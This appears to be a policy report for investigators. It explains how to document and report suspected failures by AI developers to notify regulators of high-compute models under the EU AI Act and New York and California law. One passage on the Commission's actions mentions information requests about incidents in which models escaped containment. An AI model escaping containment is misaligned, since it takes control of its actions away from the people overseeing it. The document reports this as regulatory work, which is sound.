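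The AI Office prefers to start with informal compliance dialogues, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

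The requirement of intent or negligence in the European Commission's *Article 101* protects some developers who miss the deadline. A company that carefully estimated 8 × 10^24 FLOP and ended just over 10^25 has a reasonable defence, much stronger than that of a company that never made an estimate.

The €15 million figure applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, including one with no revenue. Renting H100s for a 10^25 FLOP training run would cost a similar amount, $14 million. For a laboratory that has raised billions, losing access to the EU market could matter more than the fine.

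The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting on the day of the infringement or, if the infringement continues, on the day it ends. Each information request restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The regulation has no rule on whether a failure to notify counts as continuing until the developer notifies. Investigators should therefore keep their evidence for ten years or more.

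### What an information request can settle

A memory test estimated that an anonymous model had a trillion parameters, and the estimate of its training compute ranged from 3 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which spans the EU threshold. The developer has the actual numbers. Article 91, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, allows the Commission to request the provider's documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance.

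A lead can help the regulator by including a precise question for the developer, such as "How many operations has training this model used, including reinforcement learning and the generation of discarded synthetic data, and when did you first expect the total to exceed 10^25?" Unless the total is very close to the threshold, an honest answer settles whether the model has crossed it, which outsiders could not establish with months of estimation.

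A request can also settle who made a model. Many people thought Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's, and a private question to DeepSeek could have ruled that out without a public accusation. But as worded, Article 91 lets the Commission question only a model's provider, so it has to pick a developer to ask. It can't use this article to make a marketplace name an anonymous client, though the marketplace might do so voluntarily.

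If the developer lies in its reply to the Commission, that is a second infringement, because Article 101 covers incorrect, incomplete and misleading answers separately. The lie may be easier to prove than the first infringement, but the Commission still has to notice it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute.

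Public evidence is useful for that check. Suppose a developer reports 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but contracts and permits suggest that it ran 10,000 H100s on the model for two months. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Failed experiments might explain the difference, and the Commission can ask for the records.

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The 2026 regulation lets it demand the weights, the source code, server access and the same access that the provider's staff have. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider can't watch the tests. With the weights, examiners could count the parameters and compare the model directly with answers saved from an anonymous endpoint. They would still need the training records to calculate compute.

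### What the Commission has done so far

There is no official sign that the Commission has used any of these powers over a missing notification. The most recent account, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026), mentions no qualified alert, no designation and no action for failure to notify. At that meeting, the AI Office briefed the panel on its first enforcement actions. The panel had already contributed questions to information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment. The topics for the panel's early work were evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control, but not finding un-notified models.

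This silence is weaker evidence that no alerts have been sent than that no models have been designated. The panel sends alerts through a secure interface, and Article 90 doesn't oblige anyone to announce them. A designated model should appear on the public list that Article 52 requires, although that list doesn't seem to exist yet.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to dozens of companies (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)) and concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, concludes from the requests that the AI Office expects companies to have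 checked whether their models meet the systemic-risk criteria. A company that has done this check knows whether it owes a notification, so the requests indirectly concerned unregistered models. The Commission's announcements give no sign that it has yet handled a lead from an outsider, so it is unclear how it would treat one.

### New York and California

From 1 January 2027, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will collect the disclosure statements and publish the list of filers. If a large developer hasn't filed, the office may impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus the fees the company should have paid, after giving it notice and a hearing. A full year without a statement would cost $365,000 before those fees, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file.

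The state's attorney general can seek much more, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. These penalties apply to missing publications and reports, false statements, and breaches of a company's own safety framework. Private parties can't sue under the law, so an outsider can only pass on what they know. The office must set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, but a missing statement isn't one. Unless the office creates a channel for leads about missing statements, they would have to be sent by ordinary letter.

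Proof should be easier to assemble in New York than in the EU. The office knows who has filed, large companies' revenue is often public, and the lead doesn't have to identify a particular model if the company has clearly trained one with more than 10^26 FLOP.

California requires developers to publish certain documents but does not require a filing. A dated copy of a company's website can show that a required document is missing, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

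### What to put in a lead

A lead should include a separate confidence grade for each of the four propositions that a finding must establish. The table shows example grades for an anonymous model that an investigator attributes to "developer A", with the fourth proposition split into its two halves. The probabilities are invented, and each is conditional on the propositions above it being true.

| Proposition | Evidence to attach | Confidence |
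|---|---|---|
| The model exists | Saved answers, copies of the listing | 99% |
| Developer A made it | Launch specifications, token counts on long prompts | 85% |
| Its compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP | An estimated range, with every assumption | 40% |
| The EU duty applied to it | Proof of sale or use in the EU, release date | 80% |
| Developer A did not notify | None that an outsider can get | 5% |

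Multiplying the first four figures gives a 27% chance that developer A owed a notification. Including the fifth gives a 1.3% chance that it broke the law. If the Commission checks its mailbox and finds no notification from developer A, the chance of a breach rises only to 1.8%, because the most likely explanation is that the company didn't owe one. But if the company then confirms that it made the model, offered it in the EU and used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, little is left to dispute. The investigator should therefore write that developer A may have owed a notification, and leave the claim of a breach to the Commission.

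The evidence has to withstand hostile scrutiny years later. Investigators should keep the raw responses with the exact prompts, times and account settings, and include the tests that failed or pointed to another developer. An invoice to a customer in the EU is better proof that the model was on the Union market than a screenshot of a web page. The Commission treats a digital submission as not received if the file is unusable, contains malware or carries an electronic signature that it can't verify. Anyone who sends testing code should also send the results in plain text.

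The lead should state each rival explanation specifically enough for the regulator to check, and name the document or answer that would confirm it. Developer A may have licensed the model from someone else, or distilled it from a larger one and stayed under the threshold. It may have notified the Commission in confidence. The model may also be an old one under a new name, in which case Developer A has until August 2027 to comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to document which of their models have that extra time, so the Commission could ask to see the record.

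### Developers in other countries

The EU's duty to notify applies to foreign developers too if they offer the model in the EU. 高 (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the AI Act also covers foreign providers when organisations in the EU use their output. That rule is about AI systems, so if a European company buys a report written by a foreign chatbot, that probably doesn't create a duty to notify the EU about the underlying model.

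The investigator has to show that the developer made the model available to Europeans. Accepting accounts and payments from EU countries is good evidence. If the developer blocks those countries and a tester gets in by disguising their location, the test proves very little.

Enforcing the rules against a foreign developer is harder than establishing jurisdiction over it. Mätzler reports that the AI Office expects providers to have appointed a representative, and a foreign company's representative in the EU gives the Commission a contact for its questions. A developer with no representative, staff or money in the EU could ignore the Commission's questions and fines. The Commission can ask it to withdraw the model, but may then depend on marketplaces and European customers to stop offering it.

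New York's law covers foreign companies, but only for models with some link to the state. Morrison Foerster points out that California's law isn't expressly limited to developers based in California, so it may reach further. A foreign laboratory that trains a model in its own country and offers it only there is outside all three laws, even if the evidence against it is strong.

### Legal risks for the investigator

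Several of the tests that identify a model may break a contract, such as OpenRouter's terms for stealth models. A tester who breaks these terms could lose their account and might face a claim for damages. Neither Article 90 nor the 2026 regulation gives outside researchers immunity. Whether a court would enforce the terms against someone reporting to a regulator probably depends on the country.

Trade secrets law raises a related problem. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 generally allows people to study and test a publicly available product unless a valid obligation restricts them, and a marketplace's terms might be such an obligation. The directive also protects people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest, but an investigator with a 1.3% chance of having found a breach shouldn't rely heavily on that protection. It is safer to submit the catalogue evidence, which requires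 no use of the model, and propose that the Commission run the restricted tests under its own powers.

A lead sent to the Commission may not stay private. Under the 2026 regulation, people who voluntarily supply documents for proceedings agree that the provider's side may get access to them, though only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. The provider itself receives the documents those findings mention, with confidential parts blacked out, while its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, when disclosure would do more harm than good.

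The regulation is less clear about a lead that arrives before proceedings begin, but it is safer to assume the same treatment. An investigator who had help from an employee should remove anything that could identify that person before sending the file. The investigator should also mark confidential passages, because the Commission may treat unmarked material as open, and answer promptly if the Commission asks about them.

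### Reporting privately or publishing

The best reason to go to the regulator first is that most suspicions of this kind will be wrong. A public accusation can hurt a company's share price and sales before anyone has checked whether a notification exists. It can also hurt the accuser. In England, for example, someone sued for publishing a damaging statement has to prove that it is substantially true or rely on another defence, such as public interest.

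Publication also warns the developer, which can withdraw the model or change its reported token counts before anyone collects more evidence. A detailed account of the identification method shows other developers what to disguise. Contacting the developer privately carries some of the same risk, so it makes sense to preserve all the evidence first. If the regulator has already shown interest, the investigator should ask it whether contact would interfere.

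There are also good reasons to publish. Outsiders can find mistakes that an investigator missed, as several people did with the theories about Ox Alpha. A regulator may also do nothing with a lead, and publication puts pressure on both the regulator and the developer. The Commission's complaints tool gives the investigator a reference number, but a letter may not get even that. Compliance dialogues are confidential, so an investigator could wait for years without learning whether the AI Office dismissed the lead or never read it.

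Many security researchers who find a flaw in someone's software tell the company first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. An investigator could do the same by sending the lead to the AI Office with a proposed publication date, and postponing publication if the Office asks for time and gives a reason. The date should not commit the investigator to publishing everything. Naming the probable developer of an anonymous model, with the evidence and the error rates, is a much smaller claim than saying that the developer broke the law.

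The case for waiting is weaker when the missing item is a document the law requires a company to publish, because anyone can check the company's website. The investigator should still ask the company first, in case the document is on another page or the company disputes that the law covers its model. If the company gives no convincing answer within a week or two, there is little reason to keep the omission private.
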